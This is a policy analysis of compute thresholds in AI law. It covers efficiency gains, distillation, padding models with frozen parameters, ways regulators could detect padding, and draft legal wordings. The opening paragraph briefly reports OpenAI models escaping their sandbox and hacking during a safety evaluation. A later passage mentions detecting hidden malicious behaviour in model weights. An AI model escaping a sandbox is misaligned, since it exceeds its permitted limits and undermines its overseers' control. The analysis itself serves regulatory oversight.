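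Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state said the hack fell short of SB 53's reporting threshold. The state may not have meant the compute threshold. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two other reasons the hack wasn't reportable. Developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running. On that account, the hack would not have been reportable even with a lower compute threshold.

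California may soon rely less on the compute threshold. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations on 18 November under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies.

### More capability from each operation

The legal thresholds measure only training compute, C, but a model's capability depends roughly on E × C, where E is how much the developer gets out of each operation compared with the methods of some fixed year.

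Suppose, for illustration, that E triples every year. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026 would then match one trained with 27 times as much, or 1.35 × 10^27 FLOP, in 2023, when the Biden administration chose the 10^26 threshold. The 2026 model would fall below the threshold even though its 2023 equivalent would have used 13.5 times the threshold amount.

Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that something like this is happening, and that it has sped up. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss is a model's test loss before any later training, and OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. They found that the loss fell by about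 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the change and by about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

Larger training runs alone could hardly have done this. Under the usual scaling law, each tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss by a fixed percentage, so making the loss fall 7.1 times as fast requires raising compute's yearly growth factor to roughly the 7.1th power. If OpenAI's runs had been growing 4.5-fold a year, the trend for notable models, they would have had to start growing more than 40,000-fold a year. Even if they had only been doubling each year, they would have had to start growing about 140-fold a year.

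So OpenAI probably improved its algorithms, its data or both. The figures don't show how much each contributed. The test sample is OpenAI's own code, so training on more code of that kind could explain part of the drop. The exact ratio is also uncertain because it is based on 13 models from one company.

Pretraining loss also misses some of the improvement. Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. Two OpenAI models show how much this stage can add. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

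A legal count would reflect some of that difference, because the laws include reinforcement learning in training compute. How much it would reflect depends on how many operations OpenAI used for reinforcement learning. If they were a small share of the total, a regulator would see nearly identical counts for two very different models.

### Starting from a model that already exists

Better algorithms help every developer that learns of them. Other savings depend on having a trained model to start from.

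In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". Suppose a teacher took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and the student has 20 billion parameters and trains on 20 trillion tokens. By the rule of six, the student's own training takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the European systemic-risk threshold and a fortieth of California's. Yet the student may have acquired much of the teacher's capability, and the European guidelines let its developer leave the teacher's training compute out of the count.

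A developer can also continue training an existing model, or enlarge one by adding parameters to a small trained model, usually so that it behaves almost as before, and then training the larger version. Enlarging a model is a little like padding it, but the new parameters learn during training, and the larger model needs less training than it would from a random start.

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) roughly estimates that reusing an existing model can cut training compute about tenfold, and that enlarging a trained model can save 20 to 76 percent. These estimates come from published experiments with particular techniques rather than measurements of frontier training runs, so they are a better guide to what is possible than to what is typical.

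Even the lowest of these figures could matter near a threshold. A model that would normally take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to train is above the European threshold. A 20 percent reduction would bring it to 9.6 × 10^24, just below the threshold, and a 76 percent reduction would bring it to 2.9 × 10^24.

But these savings shrink when a law counts compute from earlier training, as the European and American texts do. A developer that enlarges a small model must count the small model's training too, so only the net saving lowers its total. If it continues training a model that already took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the total starts from that figure. Distillation is harder for such a rule to cover, because the student is a new model with new parameters and the teacher's operations belong to a different training run.

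The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (August 2026) groups distillation with three other ways of deriving a cheap model from an expensive one: quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer digits; pruning, which removes the least useful parameters; and sparse upcycling, which turns an ordinary trained model into a mixture-of-experts model. Only distillation clearly escapes a cumulative count. The other three make a model cheaper to run or improve, but they keep parameters that the original run trained, so there is a good argument that that run's operations still count.

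### Computation at the time of use

Developers can also move computation from training to use. A reasoning model writes out its steps at length before it answers, and a developer can have it try a problem many times and pick the best attempt.

Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP to write an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it first writes 100,000 tokens of working, it uses about 2 × 10^16 FLOP. None of this is training, so the compute counted toward the legal threshold is the same in both cases, even if the model only answers correctly after writing out the working.

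The user pays for this extra computation with every question, whereas training is a one-time expense. That limits how widely people can use the extra ability, but it does little to reduce the risk when one good answer could do serious harm. A regulator also can't judge in advance how capable such a model is without deciding how long it may work on a problem.

### Compute as a first filter

People who favour compute thresholds already know about these problems. Heim and Koessler, in a 2024 paper also called *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They defend it as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination but doesn't by itself decide what their developers must do. They argue that no other measure has the same combination of advantages for this purpose. Compute correlates with capability, developers can quantify it, outsiders can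 verify it, and it is available early.

The last of these is probably the most important in practice. Developers can't run a capability test until the model exists, and by then they may already be using it internally. A compute count can give both the developer and the regulator warning months earlier.

Erben and colleagues' argument about circumvention also applies here. A developer can leave a worrying benchmark result out of its report without making the model worse, but halving the compute raises the loss by about 3.5 percent, according to the 2020 scaling curve.

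A company that stayed just below 10^26 FLOP to avoid California's AI safety law would normally fall behind competitors that went well past that line. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* mentions observers who fear that companies will do this, but the worry may be overdone.

McCandlish's disclosure weakens that argument without refuting it. Less compute means less capability when E is fixed, as it is for one developer with one set of methods. But E varies across developers and from year to year, so a model trained with half the compute can be the better one. A company with unusually good methods can therefore stay below the threshold while giving up little capability. Nothing suggests that Anthropic held its models under 10^26 FLOP to avoid regulation, and it had reason to train efficiently anyway because doing so saves money.

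How well the filter defence works depends on what happens to the models the filter misses. The European Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if its capabilities warrant it, so compute is only the first stage in the EU. California's definition has no second stage. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, legislators removed models below the compute threshold from the bill to address opponents' concerns. Heim and Koessler's case therefore supports the European design much better than the Californian one.

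### The case against the proxy

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. If she is right, a fixed compute threshold would be unreliable from the start and become less reliable over time.

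The Center for Data Innovation also finds no strong technical basis for the present thresholds. When the Biden administration chose 10^26 operations, no model on the market had reached that level, and Grok 3 became the first in February 2025. The center cites an Epoch AI projection that roughly 30 notable models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a handful of systems would then impose risk frameworks and reporting duties on many that pose no catastrophic risk, while missing efficient models that do.

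These complaints can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. More models cross a fixed line as developers use more compute, including many that are no longer near the frontier. Meanwhile, better methods let developers reach the ability that once required 10^26 FLOP with less compute.

The projections may also be too high. They rely on outside estimates of how much compute developers use, and McCandlish says such estimates have generally been too high for Claude. If the same is true of other companies, fewer models will cross the threshold than Epoch AI expects. The threshold would then be less of a burden, but it would also miss more of the strongest models.

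Defenders of compute thresholds can fairly easily answer the complaint that thresholds cover too many models. The Commission can exempt a model that turns out to be weak, and legislators can raise a threshold or keep the duties light. Models that a threshold misses are a harder problem, because nobody has to report them.

The Center proposes that Congress ask the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. Such a definition would be closer to what legislators care about. But unlike with a compute threshold, a developer couldn't be sure before training whether the law would apply, and officials would have to keep choosing new tests as models mastered the old ones. Tests can also miss a danger if the evaluators don't know how to bring out what the model can do.

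Replacing compute with another single number would not avoid this problem. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed that laboratories agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Unlike compute, loss reflects better algorithms. But Lorica reports Anthropic's concern that laboratories would respond by getting more out of reinforcement learning and by finding better training methods in the meantime.

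McCandlish would keep using compute, which he calls an important foundation of AI development, but he wants regulators to also consider a model's actual capabilities and how fast AI is accelerating research. If AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, he expects progress to speed up even without much larger training runs, and compute counts would then lag further behind capabilities.

### The dispute over a lower American line

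Lowering the threshold is one way to catch efficient models. When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 FLOP a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large AI developers, according to IT之家. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it can't see their figures.

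David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed 10^25 FLOP threshold on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive had appealed for federal safety legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) summarises his argument. The threshold is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP associated with leading models, so it could reach smaller firms and independent developers. Large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily, so the rule might protect them from competition.

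The comparison with 10^27 looked weaker four days later. If some frontier models took less than 10^26 FLOP, the proposed threshold is less than a factor of ten below those models. Other companies' leading models, or Anthropic's largest, may still be close to the figure Sacks had in mind.

His worry about small firms depends mostly on what "large" means. Combining SB 53's revenue test with a lower compute threshold would spare small firms most of the burden. A training run of 10^25 FLOP is also expensive. On the Commission's assumptions about H100 chips, it takes about 5.6 million chip-hours, which would cost about $11 million at two dollars per chip-hour.

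Sacks has a stronger point about firms that adapt other people's models. The laws count earlier training toward a model's total compute, so a start-up that fine-tunes a powerful open model could end up with a covered model after spending very little. A lower threshold would make this true of many more open models. Legislators could address this by limiting the duties to large developers, as Anthropic proposes, or to those that add substantial compute of their own.

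Lowering the threshold would also help only temporarily. If efficiency tripled every year, the tenfold reduction would offset about two years of progress.

### How these errors compare with padding

The table compares the running example, in which frozen random parameters double the size of a 100-billion-parameter model, with the errors that occur without padding.

| Source of the error | Count compared with ordinary training of an equally capable model | Basis |
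|---|---|---|
| 100 billion frozen random parameters | 1.7 times as high | Operations performed in the running example |
| The same padding, estimated by the rule of six | 2 times as high | Total parameter count |
| Enlarging a trained model | 1.25 to 4.2 times lower | Pistillo and Villalobos, before adding the small model's compute |
| Reusing an existing model | About 10 times lower | Pistillo and Villalobos, before adding earlier compute |
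| Three years of better algorithms | 27 times lower | Hypothetical tripling of efficiency each year |

The figures in the lower rows are rougher than those in the upper rows, and a developer can't simply multiply them together because some of the techniques overlap. Still, padding that doubles a model's size produces a smaller error than most of these techniques. Inflating a count tenfold would also require much more computation, while a tenfold error in the other direction would save the developer money.

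Developers have almost no reason to pad a model, but all of them have reasons to train more efficiently, even without a threshold. Companies are also more likely to correct an overestimate of a model's capability than an underestimate. A company whose padded model crosses the European threshold can show the Commission how weak the model is and ask to be released from the duties. A company with a strong model below the threshold has no such incentive to report it, and California's frontier law doesn't require it to.

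## How a regulator could recognise padding

The last of the five conditions is that the regulator cannot recognise padding. Erben and colleagues' study has a chapter on checking developers' compute figures, but it focuses mainly on developers who report too little. Padding makes the figure too high, so some of the study's checks work less well and one has to be reversed.

### Comparing two estimates

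Erben's group would require every provider to estimate its training compute twice, once from the model's design and training data (the architecture-based estimate) and once from the chips (the hardware-based estimate). It would treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that the provider had broken the rules. A twofold gap would be unremarkable, since the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, with a standard deviation of 0.68.

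Suppose the regulator applies the rule of six to all the parameters of a padded model, while the chips spend only four operations on each frozen one. With r frozen random parameters for every trained one, the architecture-based estimate is too high by a factor of

(6 + 6r) / (6 + 4r)

In the running example, where r is 1, the factor is 1.2. With nine frozen parameters for every trained one it is 1.43, and it can never exceed 1.5. Padding that the chips really compute therefore produces a gap too small to distinguish from ordinary error. Frozen layers that come before everything trainable take only two operations per parameter, which raises the factor to 1.5 in the running example and the upper limit to 3. But a developer would need three frozen parameters for every trained one to produce a twofold gap.

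The direction of the gap between the hardware-based and architecture-based estimates is a slightly better clue than its size. Hardware-based estimates usually include everything the chips did, so Erben's group expects them to be an upper bound. If the architecture-based estimate is higher, a regulator has reason to ask why, even if the gap is small.

A developer could close the gap by accident. Developers commonly calculate utilisation by multiplying the tokens processed per second by the operations each token should take, then dividing by the chips' peak speed. If they assume six operations for every parameter, they will calculate the padded model's utilisation as 60 percent instead of 50. The hardware-based estimate then rises from 1.5 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and matches the other estimate exactly, because both now contain the same mistake. The 60 percent figure would not look strange,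 since it is at the top of the normal range. To keep the two estimates independent, the regulator would have to ask for utilisation figures from the chips' performance counters.

Padding is easier to catch when the developer reports extra compute it never used. A developer that used 9 × 10^24 FLOP and reported ten times as much would have to explain why it had used about 5 million H100 chip-hours instead of 51 million. It could invent the chip-hours too, and Erben's group concedes that comparing a provider's own figures cannot expose a consistent fraud. An estimate based on electricity use would make the lie harder to maintain. A smaller exaggeration, such as the 40 percent that would help a modifier under the one-third rule, is well within the normal disagreement between estimates.

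### Performance that is too poor for the compute

A regulator can also use a scaling law to estimate, from a model's performance, how much compute its training probably took. Erben's group suggests investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, since their developers may have underreported it. A padded model would perform unusually badly for its reported compute, so a regulator using this rule would not flag it.

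A regulator could also easily check for poor performance, but this is a weak signal of padding. If the random layers contribute nothing, the padded model in the running example performs like one trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, although its developer reports 1.5 × 10^25. According to the 2020 scaling curve, that much extra compute should have lowered the loss by about 2.5 percent. If training efficiency tripled every year, as in the earlier illustration, the padded model would resemble an unpadded model built with methods nearly six months out of date, and plenty of developers are that far behind. Tenfold padding would look like a lag of about two years, which is more suspicious but could still be due to incompetence.

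Training after pre-training also makes test scores a less reliable sign of padding. Erben's group describes one such stage that raised the average test score of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI, from 58.2 to 61.2. The group estimates that this stage took about an eighty-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. A padded model with good late training could therefore outscore an unpadded model without it. The regulator would do better to compare losses at the end of pre-training, if the developer kept a copy of the model from then.

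### Inspecting the parameters

The most direct test is to compare each parameter in the finished model with its value at the start of training. Ordinary training changes almost all parameters, while those in a frozen layer stay exactly the same. The regulator needs either a copy of the starting values or the seed and program that generated them, so that it can regenerate the values itself.

A developer may have frozen a layer because it already held the results of earlier training, so the regulator has to trace an unchanged layer back to its origin to tell whether it is padding. A developer could also let the random parameters change by a tiny amount, so it is better to measure how much they changed than to check only whether they did.

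A regulator could also look for frozen layers in the training code, where a developer normally freezes a layer by turning off a setting for its parameters. Common training methods store running averages for each parameter they adjust, so a saved copy of the training state would have none for the frozen layers. If the developer instead padded the run by continuing to train with negligible updates, the logs would show tiny step sizes and a loss that had stopped falling.

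Without the starting values or the code, a regulator can still test whether the finished parameters look random. A grid of parameters stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and these amounts are called its singular values. For a large grid of m × n independent random numbers, with m no greater than n, an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ, nearly all the singular values lie between

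σ√n × (1 − √(m/n)) and σ√n × (1 + √(m/n))

The frozen layers in Doped Small had grids of 768 by 4,608. If σ were 0.02, their singular values would lie between about 0.80 and 1.91. The way the values are spread across this range is called the Marchenko–Pastur distribution, and *SETOL* (2025) explains that the singular values of parameter grids typically follow it before training. Training tends to push some singular values outside the range.

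Studies disagree on how reliably this comparison separates trained layers from random ones. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026), which uses a tool that makes the comparison for every layer, reports that even poorly trained layers rarely follow the random pattern. But in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022) could not reject randomness for most directions in trained networks, except those with the largest singular values. In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) then found that the trained attention-output grids, which process the result of the attention step, stayed entirely within the random range in a Pythia model with 410 million parameters and a Llama model with 8 billion.

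A regulator that tested grids one at a time would therefore accuse honest developers of padding. Testing whole layers should work better. Every grid in a frozen random MLP should follow the random pattern, but in the layers that Staats and colleagues examined closely, each trained MLP had at least one grid that clearly departed from it.

### How often such tests are wrong

Nobody appears to have published an error rate for finding frozen random layers inside an otherwise trained model. The closest figures come from *The Signs Were Always There* (2026), which looked for readable features, meaning small groups of a model's internal numbers that respond to related words. It ran the same search on fully random versions of three models as a control. None of 175 candidate features passed the test in the random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B or Gemma 3-4B, but 11 of 175 (about 6 percent) did in that of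 Mistral 7B. These are error rates per feature, whereas a regulator would need the error rate per layer.

*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) compares eight trained models with 156 versions whose layers hold random numbers. As the random versions processed text, their internal representations tended either to collapse together or to dissolve into noise, depending on the size of the random numbers. The trained models varied much less. However, the comparison involved models in which every layer was random, and trained layers on either side of a frozen one could prevent both the collapse and the noise, hiding the difference.

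Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Weight Oracles*, trained a language model to read another model's parameters and answer questions about them, including whether the model was trained or random. They do not report accuracy separately for that question. On their main task, finding hidden malicious behaviour, the system caught 94 percent of the models that had it but also flagged 20 percent of clean ones. The models it read had only about 2,000 parameters each, and the method becomes impractical beyond a few million parameters.

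A determined developer could also defeat the singular-value test by combining the singular values of a trained grid with random directions and freezing the result. The resulting grid would pass as trained although it held almost nothing learned in training. Comparing it with its starting values would still show that it hadn't changed.

### Training a small version with and without the extra layers

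A layer that is random and frozen isn't necessarily useless. To find out whether it is, the regulator needs to know how good the model would have been if it had been trained without the layer. Deleting the layer from the finished model wouldn't show this, because the surrounding layers have adapted to its output and the model would probably get worse even if the layer was useless.

A small controlled comparison can show whether frozen parameters are padding. For the running example, the regulator could train three models on the same 20 billion tokens: one with a billion trained parameters, one with a billion trained parameters plus a billion frozen random ones, and one with two billion trained parameters. The 2020 curve predicts about 5 percent lower loss for the third model than for the first. If the second model does no better than the first, its extra layers are padding. If it comes close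 to the third, the extra layers do improve the model.

The three runs take 1.2, 2.0 and 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 315 H100-hours in total at the European Commission's assumed speed and utilisation. Doing each run three times, to measure how much results vary by chance, would cost less than $2,000 at two dollars per H100-hour. The developer could object that its layers help only at full size. A small experiment can't rule that out, but it would at least shift the burden of explanation to the developer.

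This comparison also works for padding made of trainable parameters, such as redundant pairs of grids, which tests for frozen or random values would miss. As long as the pairs remain in the model, the regulator can also see from its design that nothing separates the two grids in each pair.

Once the developer merges the pairs, however, the finished model contains no trace of the padding. This is the hard case, because removing the padding before release is what makes it useful under the one-third rule. In the earlier example with 67 billion redundant parameters, the released model's size and training data imply 9 × 10^24 FLOP, while the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, about 1.7 times as much. That ratio is within the normal range, so the regulator would need the training code or a copy of the model saved during training to detect the padding.

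### What a regulator can demand

The European Union's AI Office can obtain most of this evidence. *Annex XI* (2024) lists the architecture and number of parameters among the technical documentation the AI Act requires, and Article 91 lets the Commission request further information. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, if that information is insufficient to judge compliance. The AI Office may also do so to investigate systemic risks.

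Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), access can include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything the provider's employees can reach. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

| Check | Evidence needed | Likely route for the AI Office |
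|---|---|---|
| Compare two compute estimates | Parameters, tokens, chip-hours, measured utilisation | Technical documentation and Article 91 |
| Compare performance with compute | Declared compute and test results | Documentation, then its own tests |
| Compare parameters with their starting values | Final weights, plus a starting copy or seed | Article 92 for the weights; probably Article 91 for the rest |
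| Read the training settings | Training code and logs | Article 92 for the code; probably Article 91 for the logs |
| Test for randomness | Final weights | Article 92, or a download if the model is open |
| Train small versions | Design, training method and sample data | Articles 91 and 92 |

The regulation does not mention training logs or copies of the model saved during training. Employee-level access might cover them, but a provider could argue that this means access to the model, not to records of how it was made. Requesting them under Article 91 is safer. Neither route works if the provider has deleted the files, so requiring providers to keep them would help more than giving the regulator another power to request them.

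California's law is much weaker on this point. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critical paper from an advocacy group, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. *Trust but Verify* is more favourable, and says the law empowers government bodies to check what companies claim. But checking claims about safety practices is a much weaker power than demanding a model's weights to see which ones changed during training. An attorney general who brought a case could probably obtain such records through the courts, but would first need a reason to suspect something. New York's law takes the same approach, and Illinois's yearly audits would help only if the auditor examined the compute figures.

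### Evidence from outside the developer

Cloud companies that rent out chips have records the developer can't easily rewrite. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that billing and basic hardware data can probably show whether a customer ran a large training job and how much compute it used. These records would expose a developer that reported compute it never used. If the chips really did the extra computation, the records would only confirm the inflated total, because finer details require access to the customer's code and data. Some developers also own their data centres, so a cloud company wouldn't have records of training done there. EU officials would need foreign cooperation to check data centres outside Europe, which make up about three quarters of the world's total.

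A whistleblower could explain why the extra layers were added, which none of these records show. Somebody has to write the code for 100 billion useless parameters, and somebody has to approve 3.4 million additional chip-hours, so these people may know the reason. The AI Act extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

The fifth condition therefore fails in Europe once the AI Office investigates, at least for frozen random layers that remain in the model. It is much closer to holding before an investigation, because the office would have little reason to open one based on the compute estimates or test scores. Padding that the developer removes before release could well escape notice. In the American states, even crude padding could go undetected, but developers have no reason to try it there because the thresholds are fixed.

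## How the definitions could be worded

Inspection powers help only if the law specifies what an inspector should count. Lawmakers could try to define the count so that it excludes padding, but wording that excludes useless parameters or operations can easily exclude useful ones too. The next two tables compare illustrative draft wordings, some of which resemble phrases already in law.

### Three ways to count parameters

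The first table applies three wordings to the hard cases described earlier. All sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Illustrative wording | 1 trained, 1 frozen random | 70 frozen pretrained, 0.3 in a new adapter | 84 in use, 80 in unused experts | 1, enlarged to 20 with redundant trainable layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All parameters in the model" | 2 | 70.3 | 164 | 20 |
| "Parameters that training may change" | 1 | 0.3 | 164 | 20 |
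| "Parameters set by training at any time, by anyone" | 1 | 70.3 | 84 | 20 |
| *Correct count without padding* | 1 | 70.3 | 84 | 1 |

The total parameter count is the easiest definition to apply, since anyone with the model file can calculate it. It includes every kind of padding, but in these four cases it never makes a capable model look small.

A definition that counts only "trainable" parameters could let a developer take a capable model outside the law by freezing it, which takes almost no effort. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model in the ordinary way, freezes all of it, then adds a million new parameters and trains only those for a few minutes. The finished model is as capable as before, but only a million of its parameters count, far below the one billion in the House transparency bill. Legislators who chose "trainable" to keep out padding would be replacing a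 fairly harmless error, counting the padding, with a serious one, exempting capable models.

The third wording avoids this but could leave two gaps. When a developer averages two models or rounds a model's parameters to save space, a calculation produces the new values, so a lawyer could argue that training didn't set them. Training can also select which random parameters to keep without changing their values, as in the translation experiments described earlier. A safer draft would cover any parameter "whose value or selection results from training, directly or through later calculation".

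No version of the third wording excludes all redundant trainable layers from the count. Legislators could add a rule that treats two grids with nothing between them as one, but a developer could then put a nonlinear step between them that almost never changes anything, and the legislators would need another rule. Adding such rules isn't worthwhile for a fixed threshold, because nobody gains from the padding. The third wording is also harder to apply than the total, since a company that downloads a model may not know which of its parameters somebody else trained. It would be most useful where a government rewards large models.

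### Three ways to count operations

In the second table, every model trains on 15 trillion tokens. The adapter trains on another 10 billion tokens, and its column includes the compute from the base model's original training. All figures are in FLOP.

| Illustrative wording | 100 billion trained parameters, 100 billion frozen random | Adapter on a 70-billion-parameter model | 24 billion active parameters, plus unused experts | 100 billion useful parameters, 67 billion redundant trainable |
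|---|---|---|---|---|
| "All operations performed in training" | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| "Operations that serve parameter updates" | 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
| "Operations intended to enhance capability" | 9 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 or 1.5 × 10^25 |
| *Correct count without padding* | 9 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 |

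The first two wordings agree in these cases but would differ for a block whose output the program multiplies by zero.

The third wording is the worst of the three for a regulator because, as with one reading of recital 111, the developer's intentions can determine which side of the European Union's 10^25 threshold the padded model falls on.

All three wordings need another phrase that counts earlier training, no matter who did it. Without it, the adapted model's count falls from 6.3 × 10^24 to about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a two-thousandth of the correct figure.

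### Letting developers subtract useless compute

A legislature could count every operation by default but exempt "operations that do not improve the model". However, a developer could then describe useful operations as useless.

Suppose an ordinary training run takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and its developer claims that the last sixth achieved nothing. By the 2020 scaling curve, leaving out that sixth would raise the loss by only about 0.9 percent, which might not show up on a capability test. If the regulator accepted the claim, the count would fall to 10^25 FLOP and the European presumption would not apply, since it covers only models above that figure. The developer could then make much the same argument about the sixth before it, because hardly any small part of a training run makes a visible difference by itself, even though the parts together produce the whole model.

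Putting the burden of proof on the developer would help. For example, a rule might read: "Count every operation performed in training. A developer may subtract operations only by proving that, taken together, they did not improve the model." The words "taken together" prevent a developer from subtracting the whole run in small parts by arguing that each part made no difference on its own.

However, no experiment can prove that an improvement is exactly zero, so the rule would need a margin. A fixed margin of 1 percent would let the developer in the example exclude the last sixth of its run from the count. A better rule would compare the improvement with what ordinary training would have achieved with the same number of operations. In the example, 6 × 10^24 FLOP of ordinary training would have lowered the loss by about 2.5 percent, so the rule might require proof that the frozen layers lowered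 it by less than a tenth of that. The last sixth of an ordinary run would clearly fail this test.

Few developers would need such a rule. It would help a developer that had accidentally padded a model and ended up just above a threshold. The rule would matter more in California than in Europe, where that developer can already contest the whole model's classification.

The test Erben and colleagues propose, based on parameter updates, is easier to apply because a regulator can usually check it from the training code. It sometimes counts padding, but under a fixed threshold that is a reasonable tradeoff for not having to judge which operations were useful.

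### Counting everything a project spends

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a broader count. Under their seven principles, regulators would:

1. count all the money and compute that a project actually spends;
2. leave out what went into open resources that already existed;
3. leave out activities undertaken only to reduce risks to society;
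4. allow reasonable estimates;
5. require itemised reports;
6. set independent thresholds for cost and compute;
7. update the thresholds and standards regularly.

The first principle would count padding in full, whether frozen or trainable. It also conflicts with the narrower rules of the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, a set of recommendations from an industry consortium.

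| What the developer computes | Casper and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation to save memory | Counted | Left out | Need not be counted |
| Discarded versions and failed experiments | Counted | Discarded versions left out | Exploratory research and failed synthetic-data experiments need not be counted |
| Training a private teacher model | Counted | Left out if the teacher and student never train as one model | Need not be counted |
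| Earlier training of an open model that the developer builds on | Left out | Counted when developers combine models and train the result | Counted |
| Training done only to reduce risks to society | Left out | No specific rule | Counted if it updates parameters |

The largest practical difference is in distillation. In the earlier example, the student took only 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. If the same project also trained the teacher, Casper's group would add the teacher's 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the total would exceed every systemic-risk or frontier threshold now in law.

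Whether a definition counts discarded versions can matter almost as much. A developer might train ten versions of a model at 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and release the best. The Forum would count only the released version, while Casper's group would count all ten, for a total of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer used the first nine versions to decide how to train the tenth, those nine contributed something to it.

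The narrower rules have the better case on recomputation. A developer short of memory may repeat the whole forward pass during the backward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The unpadded 100-billion-parameter model would then take 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 9 × 10^24 and cross the European threshold. Another developer could train an identical model on chips with more memory and stay below it. The Forum excludes recomputation because it saves memory without making the model more capable.

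The second principle would help start-ups that adapt powerful open models, since they would count only their own work. But the adapter in the second table would also count only about 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP if the model underneath were open. If the principle were loosely worded, a developer could publish a base model, adapt it the next day and leave the original training out of its count. The exclusion should therefore cover only resources that somebody else produced.

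Erben and colleagues oppose exclusions like the one in the third principle. They argue that nobody can cleanly separate techniques that make a model safer from those that make it more capable, because safety training can do both. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and more useful. Casper's group limits the exclusion to activities undertaken *only* to reduce risk, which narrows the problem but again makes the count depend on why an activity was undertaken.

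### Itemised reports and separate cost thresholds

The most useful of the seven principles for dealing with padding is probably the itemised report. The European Commission currently expects a provider that crosses the systemic-risk threshold to report one compute figure, to two significant figures, and describe how it made the estimate. An itemised report on the padded model might look like this, assuming that the developer recomputed the whole forward pass:

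| Illustrative item | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Trained layers | 9 × 10^24 |
| Frozen random layers | 6 × 10^24 |
| Recomputation | 6 × 10^24 |
| Total | 2.1 × 10^25 |

Regulators with different rules could all use this report, each subtracting the items its own law excludes. They could also change those rules later without asking the developer to redo the report. A developer that wanted to hide padding would have to list it under a false heading, which is harder to excuse as a disagreement over method than a single inflated total.

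Casper's group acknowledges that its approach would burden developers further and create information-security risks. Thousands of small experiments are tedious to track, and many add almost nothing to the compute total. The Frontier Model Forum would accept approximations that together change the total by less than 5 percent, which is stricter than the 20 percent limit in Erben's proposal. The 17 billion frozen parameters that put the running example just above the European threshold would exceed the 5 percent limit.

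Confidentiality is also a serious objection, because an itemised report would show competitors how a company divides its compute between pretraining, reinforcement learning and synthetic data. According to IT之家, McCandlish acknowledged that even his brief disclosure about Claude's training compute had a competitive downside. Regulators could keep the breakdown secret and publish only whether a model crossed the threshold, but they would then need to protect a file that competitors and foreign governments would like to steal.

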